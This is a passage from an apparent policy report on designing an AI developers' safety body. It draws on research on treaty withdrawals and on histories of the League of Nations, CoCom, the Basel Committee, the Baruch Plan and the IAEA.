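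An escape clause in an AI body's rules might let a member shorten a required delay if a developer outside the body released a stronger model without safeguards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework similarly lets the company adjust its own requirements in that situation, but OpenAI decides for itself when the condition applies. A joint body could instead give that decision to an independent panel, so that members couldn't invoke the clause just because a rule was inconvenient.

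Exit clauses are more common in organisations that decide by majority or weighted vote than in those that require unanimity. Members that might be outvoted apparently want assurance that they can leave. An AI developer would probably want the same assurance before joining a body in which its competitors could outvote it.

Almost half of the economic and human rights agreements in Koremenos's sample formally provide for punishment, though far fewer of the environmental and security agreements do. Governments usually have an existing organisation impose the punishment. AI developers could likewise write the standards themselves and leave fines to a regulator, which would avoid some of the antitrust problems of rivals punishing each other.

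Koremenos argues that governments choose a treaty's features to suit the problem. They need an outside party to punish cheating when each member would gain by breaking rules that the others keep, but not when they only have to agree on a common technical standard, because nobody gains by departing from it afterwards. An AI safety body could therefore introduce a common incident-report form without penalties, but a rule that delays releases would probably need them.

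### Which organisations receive authority

Hooghe and Marks argue that governments delegate to independent staff mainly to save effort. The more members an organisation has and the more subjects it covers, the harder it is for them to settle everything themselves.

On that reasoning, an AI body with five members would need few independent staff, since five chief executives can meet in one room. But the members have another reason to delegate, because reviewing new models together would reveal each company's secrets to its competitors. Independent staff could examine a model and tell the other members only whether it had passed.

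### Whether authority drives members out

The largest dataset on withdrawals, from von Borzyskowski and Vabulas's *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (2026), covers 534 formal organisations and 198 countries. It lists 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year, compiled mainly from news reports, along with the organisations' archives and other sources. Countries were no more likely to leave organisations with more authority or tougher enforcement.

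Countries did leave more often when they wanted different policies from most other members, and when their power was declining. A declining country has a reason to threaten to leave now, because it will have less bargaining power later. By the same reasoning, a developer losing ground to its rivals would be the most likely to leave an AI body.

Daßler and Heinkelmann-Wild (2021), in *International Authority, Democracies, and Exit from International Organizations*, reached a different conclusion about authority. Their conference draft used an earlier version of the same dataset, with 188 withdrawals between 1945 and 2014. They had more than 160,000 observations, each covering one country's membership of one organisation in one year. They measured pooling by whether an organisation made obligatory decisions by majority vote, and delegation on a scale from 0 to 6 that gave most weight to an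 independent secretariat and added points for monitoring, enforcement and dispute settlement.

Pooling made withdrawal more than twice as likely. According to the draft, going from no delegation to full delegation made withdrawal almost four times as likely, although the coefficient in its main results implies a figure closer to 2.7. Withdrawal remained rare in either case. A member with a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaving each year would have about a 2 per cent chance of leaving within twenty years, and pooling would raise that to about 4 per cent.

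Pooling and delegating authority made little difference to countries whose preferences were close to those of the other members. They mattered most for democracies that often disagreed with the majority. Britain, for example, left UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, in 1985 after a majority rejected its proposals for reform.

Daßler and Heinkelmann-Wild think democracies leave international organisations more readily because voters can punish a government that accepts unpopular decisions. Shareholders might put similar pressure on a chief executive, but AI companies don't fit the comparison well. Zuckerberg and Musk have unusually firm control of their companies, yet Meta and xAI have been the most selective of the five leading developers about joining.

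In another paper, *The tyranny of the majority?*, Heinkelmann-Wild and Daßler use more detailed data on major organisations. They again find that pooling is linked to more withdrawals, but this time delegation is linked to fewer. They argue that a majority can ignore the members it outvotes, while independent staff tend to look for decisions that most members can accept.

If pooling drives members out and delegation keeps them in, a study that combines the two in one measure of authority may find no effect. This could explain why von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found no link, though nobody seems to have tested that explanation. For AI developers, this pattern would favour independent staff over majority votes among competitors. The laboratory volunteers made a similar choice when they accepted cheap automatic fines more readily than punishment by other players. But the result for delegation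 changed when the researchers measured it differently, so the evidence for independent staff is weaker than the evidence against majority voting.

Members seem especially likely to leave an organisation after a leading member does. In Daßler and Heinkelmann-Wild's draft, the odds of withdrawal were about twenty times higher in the year after an organisation's largest economy left. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas say that one exit doesn't normally cause others, and that clusters of exits often come from wider political turmoil. Both findings can be true, because the largest economy seldom leaves, and turmoil could make it and other members leave at about the same time.

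Most organisations survive withdrawals, but losing a founding member makes collapse more likely. The planned Standards Authority would be more exposed to this risk because it has only three founders, all leading developers. It might survive for years without Meta but struggle if Google left.

### Threats to leave and the American withdrawals of 2026

In January 2026 President Trump announced that the United States would leave 66 international bodies. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas point out in an article for Good Authority, a political science website, that only six of them are formal organisations by their definition. The United States had previously left 18 such organisations, and never more than two in one year, so leaving six at once would still be a record.

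The six organisations that the United States left include a timber organisation and a study group on lead and zinc. It stayed in the United Nations, NATO and the World Bank, which have far more power. This is only weak evidence that authority doesn't drive members away, because the United States has unusual influence in those bodies, including a veto in the UN Security Council. A member can more easily accept a strong body if it can stop that body from acting. OpenAI might stay in a powerful AI body that it could block, while a smaller company with one vote among many might not.

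Threats to leave can also change an organisation, and counts of exits miss those that aren't carried out. In 2018 Trump threatened to take the United States out of the Universal Postal Union, which coordinates international mail. The United States negotiated lower costs and withdrew the threat before its notice period ended. By some calculations, members carry out only about 10 per cent of such threats, and about half of the countries that leave later return. Tverskoi counted more than 120 threats and more than 50 exits in 73 regional organisations between 1945 and 2022. Members of these organisations therefore seem to carry out a larger share of their threats, unless many of the exits came without one.

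*Between Crisis and Revival*, a study of regional organisations, finds that the changes made after members threaten to leave, or do leave, often strengthen the organisation. The remaining members may agree more once the most dissatisfied one has gone, and the shock may lead them to adopt reforms they had postponed. An AI body might benefit in this way if a minor member left, but if a leading developer left, the others would have to decide whether to keep restraining themselves while it continued outside the body.

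A charter could try to make threats from large members less effective. In *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations*, Daßler and Heinkelmann-Wild suggest exit clauses with special penalties for powerful members. In an AI body, each founder might deposit money that it would lose by leaving. The penalty would have to be very large to matter to Google, and a founder that expected to face it might refuse to join.

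### Whether treaties achieve their aims

A body that keeps all its members may still achieve little. In 2022 Steven Hoffman and colleagues published a review of 224 studies of treaties' effects, with a statistical analysis of the 82 better ones. *Ethical and Practical Considerations for an Agreement to Ensure Equitable Vaccine Access* summarises the main findings. Treaties often failed to achieve their intended effects, except in trade and finance. In other fields, enforcement was the main feature negotiators could change to make treaties more effective.

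Trade treaties have an advantage over most environmental and human rights treaties because members can withhold market access from a country that breaks the rules. This fits the theory of members-only benefits, though trade differs from human rights in many other ways. An AI safety body would probably resemble the environmental and human rights treaties, which have been less successful, unless membership brought a commercial benefit such as insurance or access to customers.

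Hoffman and colleagues' support for enforcement doesn't necessarily mean a body needs fines. The 2016 plan for the review, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, counted public criticism, or "naming and shaming", as a form of enforcement, along with legal penalties and fines. The review also found that successful treaties worked more through social pressure and shared norms than through long legal processes. INPO's private meetings, where chief executives saw one another's scores, relied on similar pressure.

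Selection also affects this evidence. In 2000 the political scientist Beth Simmons published a study of Article VIII of the IMF's founding agreement. Governments that accept the article promise not to restrict payments for ordinary international transactions, such as imports. Simmons found that those governments were less likely to impose restrictions, even after accounting for economic conditions, and concluded that the legal promise restrained them.

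Jana von Stein challenged this conclusion in 2005. A government might accept Article VIII only when it does not intend to restrict payments, in which case accepting it would show which governments are cooperative without changing what they do. Von Stein's statistical model allowed for unobserved differences between governments that accepted the article and those that didn't, and she found that the promise had little effect of its own.

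Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied the same year. They compared governments that had accepted the article with similar governments that hadn't, and still found that accepting it had an effect. Their method can match governments only on characteristics that researchers can measure, while von Stein's depends on assumptions about characteristics that researchers can't measure. The dispute therefore didn't settle how much accepting the article itself changed governments' behaviour.

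The same doubt applies to AI companies. When Anthropic promised in Seoul to publish a safety framework, it already had its Responsible Scaling Policy, so the promise can't have caused the policy. A better test would be a company that had no plans for a framework, signed anyway and then changed how it released its models.

### Applying the results to companies

The percentages in these studies are averages over many countries, so they are hard to apply to a body with five important members. If a rule reduced membership by 30 per cent, the body would lose one or two of the five developers, and the effect would depend on which ones. Many countries also give up little by ratifying a treaty. A landlocked country with no ships can accept strict rules on pollution at sea without changing anything, whereas strict rules on testing would require every frontier developer to change its work. High ratification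 numbers therefore probably overstate how willing developers would be to join.

Most international organisations make a departing member wait six months to a year, which gives the others a chance to negotiate. A developer might release several models in that period. The same wait would therefore cover more important decisions for a developer than it usually does for a government, and the developer's lawyers would probably ask for a shorter one.

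A court can enforce a company's promises, so the other members can rely on a company's signature more than on a government's. But the company also has more reason to refuse terms that a government might sign and later ignore.

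## Intergovernmental bodies that decided by consensus

Three bodies left a long record of how their members behaved when they disagreed, which averages over hundreds of treaties can't show. The League of Nations tried to prevent wars, CoCom restricted Western exports to Communist countries, and the Basel Committee writes rules for banks. All three decided by unanimity or consensus, and none could force a government to carry out a decision it opposed.

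### The League of Nations

In 1918 President Woodrow Wilson called for an association that would guarantee the independence of "great and small states alike", according to the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online. The League of Nations began work in 1920. In Article 10 of its 1919 Covenant, members promised to respect one another's territory and protect it against outside attack. If an attack came, the League's Council would "advise" on how to keep the promise.

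Britain, France, Italy and Japan held permanent seats on the Council, and smaller countries took turns in the others. Under Article 5, as quoted in *The Aims of the League of Nations*, a decision normally required "the agreement of all the Members of the League represented at the meeting". Article 16 obliged members to cut off trade with any member that went to war in breach of the Covenant. But in 1921 the members agreed that each government would judge for itself whether a breach had occurred, which changed the article from a penalty (level 6) to something closer to advice (level 2).

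The United States, the most powerful potential member of the League of Nations, never joined. Facing History's *The League of Nations* explains that many Americans were determined not to fight another foreign war, and Congress refused to ratify the treaty that contained the League's Covenant.

In September 1931 Japanese troops began to occupy Manchuria, in north-eastern China, and China appealed to the Council. In October thirteen Council members voted to ask Japan to withdraw by mid-November. Japan voted against, so the resolution had no legal force. With Japan's consent, the Council then sent a commission of inquiry, which took until autumn 1932 to report.

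China had meanwhile invoked another article, which allowed the Assembly of all members to adopt a report without counting China's or Japan's votes. In February 1933 the Assembly rejected Japan's justification by 42 votes to 1. A month later, Japan gave notice that it would leave the League. The two-year notice period required by the Covenant did not affect Japan's control of Manchuria, and no member imposed sanctions.

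An AI body could also deny a vote to the developer whose model is under review. That would remove the developer's veto, but the League's experience suggests that it wouldn't be enough, because the other members still had to decide whether to act after Japan was outvoted.

Members of the League of Nations acted when Italy invaded Abyssinia, now Ethiopia, in October 1935. Within days every other member of the League's Council found that Italy had broken the Covenant, and about fifty governments agreed to sanctions. They stopped selling arms to Italy, lending it money and buying its goods. They also banned exports to Italy of materials such as rubber and tin, but not oil, which the Italian army needed. American companies could have replaced any oil that League members withheld. Britain also left the Suez Canal open to Italian troopships. Italy captured the Abyssinian capital in May 1936, the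 members lifted the sanctions in July, and Italy left the League the next year.

### Whether the voting rule was to blame

A commentary in the University of Oregon's *Twentieth-Century International Organization* attributes the League of Nations' limits to the great powers. The League was "allowed only to clean the international stable" after those powers had finished riding. On this view, a different voting rule would have changed little.

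The Abyssinian case supports this view. Italy's vote didn't stop the sanctions, but Britain and France kept them mild because they wanted Italy's help against Germany. The League also had successes. In 1925 Greek troops entered Bulgaria, the Council told them to leave, and Greece withdrew and paid compensation. The great powers agreed with one another, and Greece was too weak to defy them. The voting rule was the same in 1925 and 1935, so it can't explain why one intervention worked and the other failed.

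The unanimity rule did more harm in Manchuria, where it helped Japan gain time. But the members took no action even after they finally outvoted Japan, so an earlier vote might not have saved Manchuria. The rule was also partly a product of the great powers' interests, since they would hardly have joined a League in which a majority of small countries could order them to war.

### CoCom's informal embargo

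CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, asked its members to withhold militarily useful goods from the Soviet Union, its allies and China. It began work in January 1950 with seven members, including the United States, Britain and France, and had fifteen by 1953. Australia joined in April 1989, according to the political scientist Michael Mastanduno. No member appears to have left before the committee dissolved in 1994.

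The fullest early account is *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), by the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress. The office doubted that the members had ever put their agreement in writing. Members had no legal duty to attend meetings or follow decisions, and they kept the proceedings secret. Publicity might have forced some governments to withdraw, because of opposition at home or conflicts with their own laws.

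West German officials told the office that CoCom would probably collapse if it became a formal organisation. France and others would not acknowledge it publicly, and national parliaments would have to debate the embargo. American officials also thought attempts to strengthen CoCom were unwise. This is unusually direct testimony that a body would have lost members if it had gained more authority. However, nobody tested the prediction, and officials who wanted to keep exporting had a reason to make it.

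CoCom kept separate lists for weapons, nuclear materials and industrial goods. Members rarely argued about weapons, but they did argue about industrial goods with a possible military use, such as computers and jet engines. CoCom banned the sale of some of these goods, limited the quantities of others, and required sellers of a third group to monitor how buyers used them.

In CoCom, a government that wanted to allow the sale of a banned item had to ask for an exception at a weekly meeting in Paris, where one objection was enough to block it. Unanimity therefore favoured restraint once an item was on the list, whereas deadlock in the League had let an aggressor carry on.

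An AI body could use consensus in the same way, by requiring every member's agreement to release any model that scored above a threshold, rather than to block a dangerous one. The body would then be at level 5 even though it worked by consensus. But its members would first have to agree on the threshold, and each would give its competitors a veto over its own launches.

CoCom's members suspected one another of misusing that veto. French officials complained that a country without a technology would block another's sales of it until its own companies could make it too. Foreign companies suspected the United States of delaying their requests to help American exporters, although the office found that slow American procedures contributed to the delays. A developer whose model needed a rival's approval would have similar suspicions, sometimes with good reason.

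In practice, CoCom allowed most sales. Governments submitted 1,087 requests for exceptions in 1977, and the committee rejected 31, or about 3 per cent. The United States had objected to 30 of those. The value of approved exceptions rose from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977. Companies may not have bothered to request sales that the United States was sure to oppose, so the low rejection rate doesn't prove that the controls were weak.

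Governments could also proceed after a refusal by claiming a national interest, but they did so only about a dozen times in thirty years. More often, a government with a difficult case either didn't submit it or settled it privately with the other governments. Britain did this when it first proposed to sell Harrier jets to China.

The CIA's *COCOM Book Cable* (2008), an unclassified cable from the early 1980s, calls reliance on self-reporting perhaps the greatest limit on CoCom. Exporters had to tell their governments what they were selling, and the governments had to tell CoCom. Wrubel (1989), in *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident*, describes how this could put those who reported honestly at a disadvantage. In 1976 the Cyril Bath Company, an American manufacturer, wanted to sell ten metal-forming presses to the Soviet Union. The US government first refused, then agreed because comparable French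 machines were available. France had exported those machines without asking CoCom, but never admitted it. CoCom therefore refused the American request, and Cyril Bath lost the sale.

### The Toshiba-Kongsberg sale

The best-known evasion began after a spy ring told the Soviet Union that the US Navy was tracking Soviet submarines by their propeller noise. Soviet buyers looked for machines that could cut smoother propeller blades. In 1981 the Japanese company Toshiba Machine agreed to sell them four milling machines, and the Norwegian company Kongsberg agreed to supply the computers to control the machines.

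CoCom banned the sale of machines that could move a cutting tool along three or more axes at once. Toshiba Machine sold nine-axis machines but, according to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014), told Japanese officials that they were a simpler, two-axis model for a civilian plant in Leningrad. Kongsberg, which supplied the computers, said they were for less advanced machines. The Japanese and Norwegian governments approved the exports based on these false descriptions, and the machines went to a shipyard.

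Accounts differ on how the sale was discovered. In one, an employee of a Japanese trading firm tried to blackmail his colleagues and then wrote to CoCom. In another, American officials worked out what had happened after noticing that Soviet submarines had become quieter. CoCom had no inspectors to compare the machines with their export papers.

A Tokyo court fined Toshiba Machine $15,000 and gave two executives suspended sentences, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tokyo Blasts U.S. Action on Toshiba*. The Japanese government imposed a much heavier penalty, banning the company from exporting to Communist countries for a year. King's College London puts the lost sales at more than $100 million, while the propeller machines had sold for about $17 million. A penalty that large seems enough to deter a company that expects to be caught, but Toshiba Machine had reason to think it wouldn't be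 caught.

The Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway* reports that Norwegian investigators also suspected companies in France, West Germany, Italy and Britain of breaking CoCom's rules. Of the foreign governments involved, only West Germany's cooperated with the inquiry.

Until then, Wrubel writes, the United States had overlooked its allies' evasions for fear of destroying CoCom. According to the CIA's *The Toshiba Case* (2014), American officials now used the agency's analysis "as a weapon" to persuade Japan and Norway to improve their controls. A September 1987 statement from the Reagan Library (1987) welcomed longer prison terms and stricter licensing in Japan and a planned new law in Norway. It also opposed bills in Congress to punish the two companies, arguing that the real weakness lay in national export controls.

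In 1988, Congress went ahead with a three-year ban on imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company, and on government contracts with them, according to the U.S. Code's *Title 50, Appendix—War and National Defense*. The ban on contracts also covered their parent companies, with some exceptions. Japanese officials protested that policing Japanese exports was their job. Nearly three years after the scandal, however, the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, found that Japan was committed to a far more rigorous export control system than before.

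Japan stayed in CoCom throughout. It accepted stricter enforcement because the United States threatened something worth far more to it than membership, and the committee's formal powers did not change. A private AI body couldn't make such a threat unless a government or a group of large customers backed it.

It is hard to say how much CoCom slowed the Soviet military. Some French officials called it a useful brake on technology transfer, but estimates of the damage from the Toshiba sale alone range from $1 billion to $100 billion. The members' shared fear of the Soviet Union mattered more to CoCom's survival than any procedure. The National Academies reported in 1987 that the United States had persuaded its partners to stop granting exceptions after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Their 1991 report, *Finding Common Ground*, found that support for controls on goods with civilian uses was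 eroding.

### The Basel Committee and the 1988 accord

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision is a group of central banks and bank regulators. The central bank governors of the Group of Ten countries set it up in 1974. Its charter (2018) states that it "does not possess any formal supranational authority" and that its decisions "do not have legal force". The committee decides by consensus and expects members to put its standards into their own laws by an agreed date. Measured by its powers, it is at level 3 (voluntary standards).

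Its best-known standards concern bank capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors lose anything. Capital makes a bank safer, but a bank with less of it can expand faster and lend at lower rates. A regulator that requires more capital than regulators in other countries therefore puts its own banks at a disadvantage, much as a developer that tests its models for longer may lose customers to one that doesn't.

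The 1988 Basel Accord required internationally active banks to hold capital equal to at least 8 per cent of their assets, weighted by risk. An ordinary company loan counted in full, so a bank needed $8 million of capital for $100 million of such loans. Home mortgages counted half, so a bank needed $4 million for $100 million of mortgages. Loans to the governments of rich countries required no capital.

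The United States and Britain had sped up negotiations by announcing a joint capital standard in January 1987. Other countries feared that the two would apply it to every foreign bank in New York and London. Japanese banks, which were growing quickly with little capital, needed to keep access to both cities. Japan accepted the accord but won a concession that let its banks count part of the unrealised gains on their shareholdings as capital. The concession weakened the rule when Japanese share prices fell in the 1990s.

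More than 100 countries eventually adopted the accord, though only about a dozen had taken part in writing it. Lenders and rating agencies came to treat the 8 per cent ratio as a sign of a sound bank, so a bank without it might pay more to borrow. Regulators could ask whether a foreign bank met the standard before they let it open a branch. The International Monetary Fund and the World Bank also promoted the rules. Copying the rules took less work than writing new ones. A government could also adopt them for the reputation and avoid much of the burden by enforcing them loosely.

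An AI standard could spread the same way if insurers charged less for models that met it or hospitals refused to buy any that didn't. However, outsiders can look up and compare banks' capital. A developer's claim that it has tested its model for deception is harder to check, so insurers and buyers would probably favor certified models whether or not the tests were any good.

### Peer review and delays

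Because the Basel Committee can't punish anyone, it relies on review by other members. Experts compare each member's rules with the standard and publish a grade. By 2025 they had reviewed every member's rules on capital, liquidity and large exposures. Crowdfund Insider's *Basel Committee Finds United Kingdom Largely Compliant with Net Stable Funding Ratio* (2025) reports that Britain received the second-highest grade in a recent review. In 2014 reviewers rated the European Union's capital rules "materially non-compliant", the second-lowest grade, but the EU faced no penalty and remained a member.

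These reviews show which members are behind, but they take a long time. The latest standards, the final part of Basel III, date from 2017 to 2019 and were due to take effect in January 2023. The Basel Committee's reviews of how members applied them are scheduled to run until 2030.

By the end of September 2025, the new rules on credit risk were in force in about 80 per cent of the 27 member jurisdictions. The rules on market risk, which covers losses from trading, were in force in fewer than 40 per cent. The Basel Committee's *Governors and Heads of Supervision welcome progress to implement Basel III* (2026) said in March 2026 that about 75 per cent of members had implemented the standards "or will shortly implement" them. The remaining quarter had only plans to implement them, after more than three extra years.

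The United States is the most important of the late members. Its regulators first proposed rules in 2023 that would have raised large banks' capital by about 19 per cent, according to the Swiss news report *Grossbanken müssen laut Fed künftig weniger Kapital vorhalten* (cash.ch). The banks lobbied hard against the plan, and regulators never finalised it.

US bank regulators tried again in March 2026. ABA Banking Journal's *Regulators release proposals to ease bank capital requirements* (2026) reports that the new package would lower capital requirements for the largest banks by 4.8 per cent. The Federal Reserve's board voted 6 to 1 to release it for public comment. On 1 December 2026 the Federal Reserve was still preparing the final version, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*.

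The United States could therefore adopt the Basel standard and still end up with less demanding rules than it has now, because the standard is only a minimum and American requirements already exceed it in places. Mondaq's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026) says the new version of the American rules drops surcharges that went beyond the international standard. A reviewer who checked only whether the American rules matched the Basel text would record progress even as banks' capital requirements fell.

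The American delay also affected other members. Britain postponed its version to January 2027, citing uncertainty about American plans, and the EU put off the rules on market risk. In May 2025 the central bankers and regulators who oversee the committee unanimously repeated that they expected full implementation as soon as possible (Basel Committee, 2025). Each member could sincerely want the standard and still not want its own banks to adopt it first. Anthropic's and OpenAI's conditional safety policies create the same problem.

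### When consensus produced change

| | League Council | CoCom | Basel Committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked of members | Defend one another and punish aggressors | Withhold strategic goods | Put bank standards into national law |
| Decision rule | Unanimity, with a few exceptions | Unanimity on lists and exceptions | Consensus |
| Joining and leaving | US never joined; Japan and Italy left after conflicts | Grew from 7 to 17; no known exits | Grew from about a dozen countries to 27 jurisdictions |
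| Main achievement | Settled disputes between weaker states | Kept an embargo going for 44 years | A capital rule that over 100 countries adopted |
| Main failure | Manchuria and Abyssinia | Hidden sales and unreported cases | Late and uneven adoption since 2023 |

Having few members helped CoCom and the early Basel Committee, but it wasn't enough by itself. The League's Council had only fourteen members in 1931, fewer than CoCom had for most of its history, yet Japan wanted Manchuria more than it wanted to remain a member. The five leading AI developers would meet and bargain more easily than the League's Assembly did, but one of them could still want something more than membership.

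CoCom's members cooperated more closely when they shared an interest. They all wanted to keep weapons from the Soviet Union, so they seldom disagreed about the weapons list. Cooperation on computers was weaker because some members cared more about exporting them than restricting them. AI developers probably agree most about biological weapons, since none gains customers by helping to make one. They would find it harder to agree on how long to test a profitable coding model.

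The size and frequency of decisions also seem to matter. A government that lost an argument in CoCom lost one sale and could expect a favour in a later week. Members of the League rarely faced major decisions, but those decisions could lead to war. Maggi and Morelli's model predicts this pattern. An AI body that began with weekly decisions about test results would therefore be more likely to survive than one whose first decision was to stop the industry's most valuable training run.

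The two more successful bodies also had a dominant member that wanted the rules and could offer or withhold something valuable. The United States played this role in CoCom and shared it with Britain in the talks on the 1988 Basel accord. Lenders and foreign regulators supplied much of the pressure on countries outside the Basel Committee to adopt the accord. The League had no such dominant member in 1935. The United States had not joined, and Britain and France were unwilling to risk a break with Italy.

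### Whether coercion did the work

If a powerful country pressured the other members to agree, the consensus rule may explain little of a body's success. CoCom's early years support this objection. In 1949 the United States gave Western Europe almost $6.3 billion in aid, more than three times the region's $1.8 billion of trade with Eastern Europe. In the Battle Act of 1951, the United States threatened to end aid to countries that sold restricted goods to Communist states. The embargo list grew from 86 items in 1949 to 285 in January 1952.

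The objection fits the later years less well. By 1955 Western Europe's trade with the East exceeded American aid, and by 1979 the Office of Technology Assessment thought the leverage from aid had disappeared. The list had shrunk to 149 items by 1976, but CoCom continued, and officials in Europe and Japan still considered it useful. The United States never carried out the Battle Act's threat, and it approved allied requests for exceptions partly to avoid having to.

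The United States could also apply pressure without aid, because Western Europe and Japan still relied on its military protection and companies needed its licences to resell products containing American technology. Members therefore probably accepted long lists in the early 1950s because of coercion, while a shared interest helps explain why they kept shorter ones after aid declined.

Coercion also depended on the committees. American officials could threaten Toshiba, but they couldn't inspect every Japanese export, so they needed Japanese inspectors and a common list for them to enforce. The threat to shut foreign banks out of New York and London was useful only because the banks could avoid exclusion by meeting a set standard. Consensus gave the weaker members a say in that standard, as the concession Japan won on shareholdings shows, and probably made it easier for them to accept.

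The main disadvantage of relying on a dominant member is that nobody can coerce it. The United States pressed others to accept the 1988 accord and is now late in applying its successor. The US government could support an AI body in a similar way, for instance by buying only models that met the body's standards. But if a later administration decided the standards were slowing American companies, the other members would have no equivalent threat against it.

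## Attempts to give an international body binding power

Governments have sometimes let an international body overrule them, a power the League of Nations, CoCom and the Basel Committee never had. They have also refused, and a few have accepted such a power and later taken it back. Negotiators usually argued over one or two clauses, so the record shows fairly well what they would not accept.

### The Baruch Plan for atomic energy

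In January 1946 the United Nations set up an Atomic Energy Commission to propose ways of keeping atomic energy peaceful. Its members were the eleven countries then on the Security Council, plus Canada. Only the United States had atomic bombs, and it had about half a dozen.

A plant that makes fuel for a power station can also make material for a bomb. In the Acheson-Lilienthal report of March 1946, American officials and scientists therefore concluded that promises and inspections were not enough, and that an international authority should run the dangerous plants itself. On 14 June the American delegate, the financier Bernard Baruch, presented a tougher version of their idea. In his speech, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he proposed an International Atomic Development Authority that would:

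- own or manage all atomic activities that could endanger world security
- license and inspect less dangerous ones, such as research reactors
- control the world's uranium and thorium
- carry out all research on atomic explosives

This went beyond level 6, because the authority would own the dangerous plants instead of punishing their owners. Ownership would also make inspection easier. If only the authority could lawfully run such a plant, any plant run by someone else would be a breach, and nobody would have to prove what its owner intended.

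Baruch wanted violations punished quickly, because a country that seized one of the authority's plants might build a bomb within twelve months. Under the UN Charter, any of the five permanent members of the Security Council could block a penalty, so he insisted that there be "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". Under his plan, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock once the control system was working.

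Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Governments would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each would then punish violations under its own laws, and the Security Council veto would remain. The United States would have had to disarm with no way to check whether other countries were complying.

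On 30 December, ten members of the Commission approved a report based on the American proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet Union had a veto in the Security Council, so the plan went no further.

### Which clause the Soviet Union refused

In a cable that evening, the Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946) listed Gromyko's three main objections: the report did not place atomic control within the Security Council system, it in effect revised the Charter's veto, and it did not make a ban on weapons the first step. In 1947 he also called international ownership "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable".

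Baruch's clause removing the veto attracted the most attention. Goldschmidt, who was a scientific adviser to the French delegation, explains in *A forerunner of the NPT?* that the Soviet Union had made the veto a major condition of joining the United Nations. With Poland as its only supporter on the Commission, it could expect to lose almost every vote under majority rule. Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that even delegates who applauded Baruch's speech privately called the clause "unrealistic".

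Some Americans thought the clause was useless as well. Henry Wallace, the commerce secretary, pointed out that if a country broke the treaty, the others could respond as they liked, including by going to war, whatever the Security Council decided. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, agree that the veto was strategically irrelevant. They suggest that Baruch's strong public praise for the clause left him little room to compromise on it.

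The order of the steps was probably a bigger obstacle. The authority would have begun with a survey of uranium supplies, so foreign staff would have entered the Soviet Union long before the United States had to give up its bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because the Americans could have learned what they wanted and then halted the process. The Soviet Union also kept the locations of its military and industrial sites secret to protect them from atomic attack, and inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have helped it choose targets.

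An AI body could create a similar problem if it inspected every developer's training plans first and slowed down the leader a year later. A developer that was behind would have to reveal its plans immediately and would get only a promise in return. It would have more reason to join if the leader also had to give something up at each stage.

### Whether either side wanted an agreement

The Baruch Plan's failure is weak evidence about binding power if neither the United States nor the Soviet Union would have accepted any deal. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, historians largely conclude that Baruch and his team preferred no agreement to further concessions, because they expected the United States to stay ahead for decades. One view is that Baruch designed the plan as propaganda, but the Acheson-Lilienthal group seems to have believed that its version could work, and the foreword to the House Foreign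 Affairs Committee's *The Baruch Plan* calls the proposal "an early, serious attempt". Both descriptions may be accurate, since the scientists who wrote the first draft were sincere, while Baruch, who presented the second, was sceptical.

In August 1945, Stalin ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes cables from November 1946 in which his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, proposed adding international inspection to the Soviet position because the Americans were criticising its absence. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb.

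The Soviet Union nevertheless made a more detailed offer in June 1947. It proposed a control commission whose inspectors would visit mines and plants periodically and investigate suspected violations. The commission could only make recommendations to governments and to the Security Council, where the veto would still apply. Goldschmidt told his colleagues in Paris at the time that this was a new concession. But the Western delegates kept working on the majority's plan and spent many sessions on whether the agency should own uranium still in the ground. The UN Atomic Energy Commission gave up in May 1948 after more than 200 meetings.

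Goldschmidt thinks a treaty like the Soviet offer of 1947 could have slowed the arms race considerably if every country had joined. That is speculative, because Stalin might have obstructed the inspectors. But governments later accepted something close to that offer, and they never accepted international ownership. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) notes that researchers tend to draw cautionary lessons from the Baruch Plan. Those lessons apply more clearly to ownership and the order of the steps than to inspection.

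### The atomic agency and its inspectors

President Eisenhower proposed a more modest body in December 1953, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began work in July 1957. It inspected a plant only if the government had asked for the agency's help or had agreed to inspection, often as a condition of buying a reactor or fuel from abroad. A country could therefore join the agency, build its own reactors and never admit an inspector. India and other developing countries, with Soviet support, resisted even these limited inspections.

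The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, extended the inspections. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire any and to accept inspection of all their peaceful nuclear activities. In return they gained easier access to civilian technology and some assurance about their neighbours. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) explains that the treaty contains the commitments and the agency verifies them. The five countries that already had nuclear weapons could keep them and did not have to admit inspectors, though all five later opened some civilian plants voluntarily.

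In practice, inspectors mostly checked material that a government had declared, at places agreed in advance. After the Gulf War of 1991 they discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme, partly at a site they had been visiting for years. In 1993 the agency used a rarely invoked power to demand a special inspection of two sites in North Korea. North Korea refused and said it would leave the treaty. It suspended that decision after talks with the United States, announced its withdrawal again in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

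The agency's board responded to the Iraqi discovery with the Additional Protocol, a model agreement approved in 1997. A government that accepts it must report on much more of its nuclear industry, from uranium mines to the manufacture of certain equipment. It must also admit inspectors at short notice, usually 24 hours, and let them take environmental samples to look for undeclared work. More than 140 countries have brought such a protocol into force. Nobody can impose it on the rest, and Brazil and Egypt have long declined to accept it.

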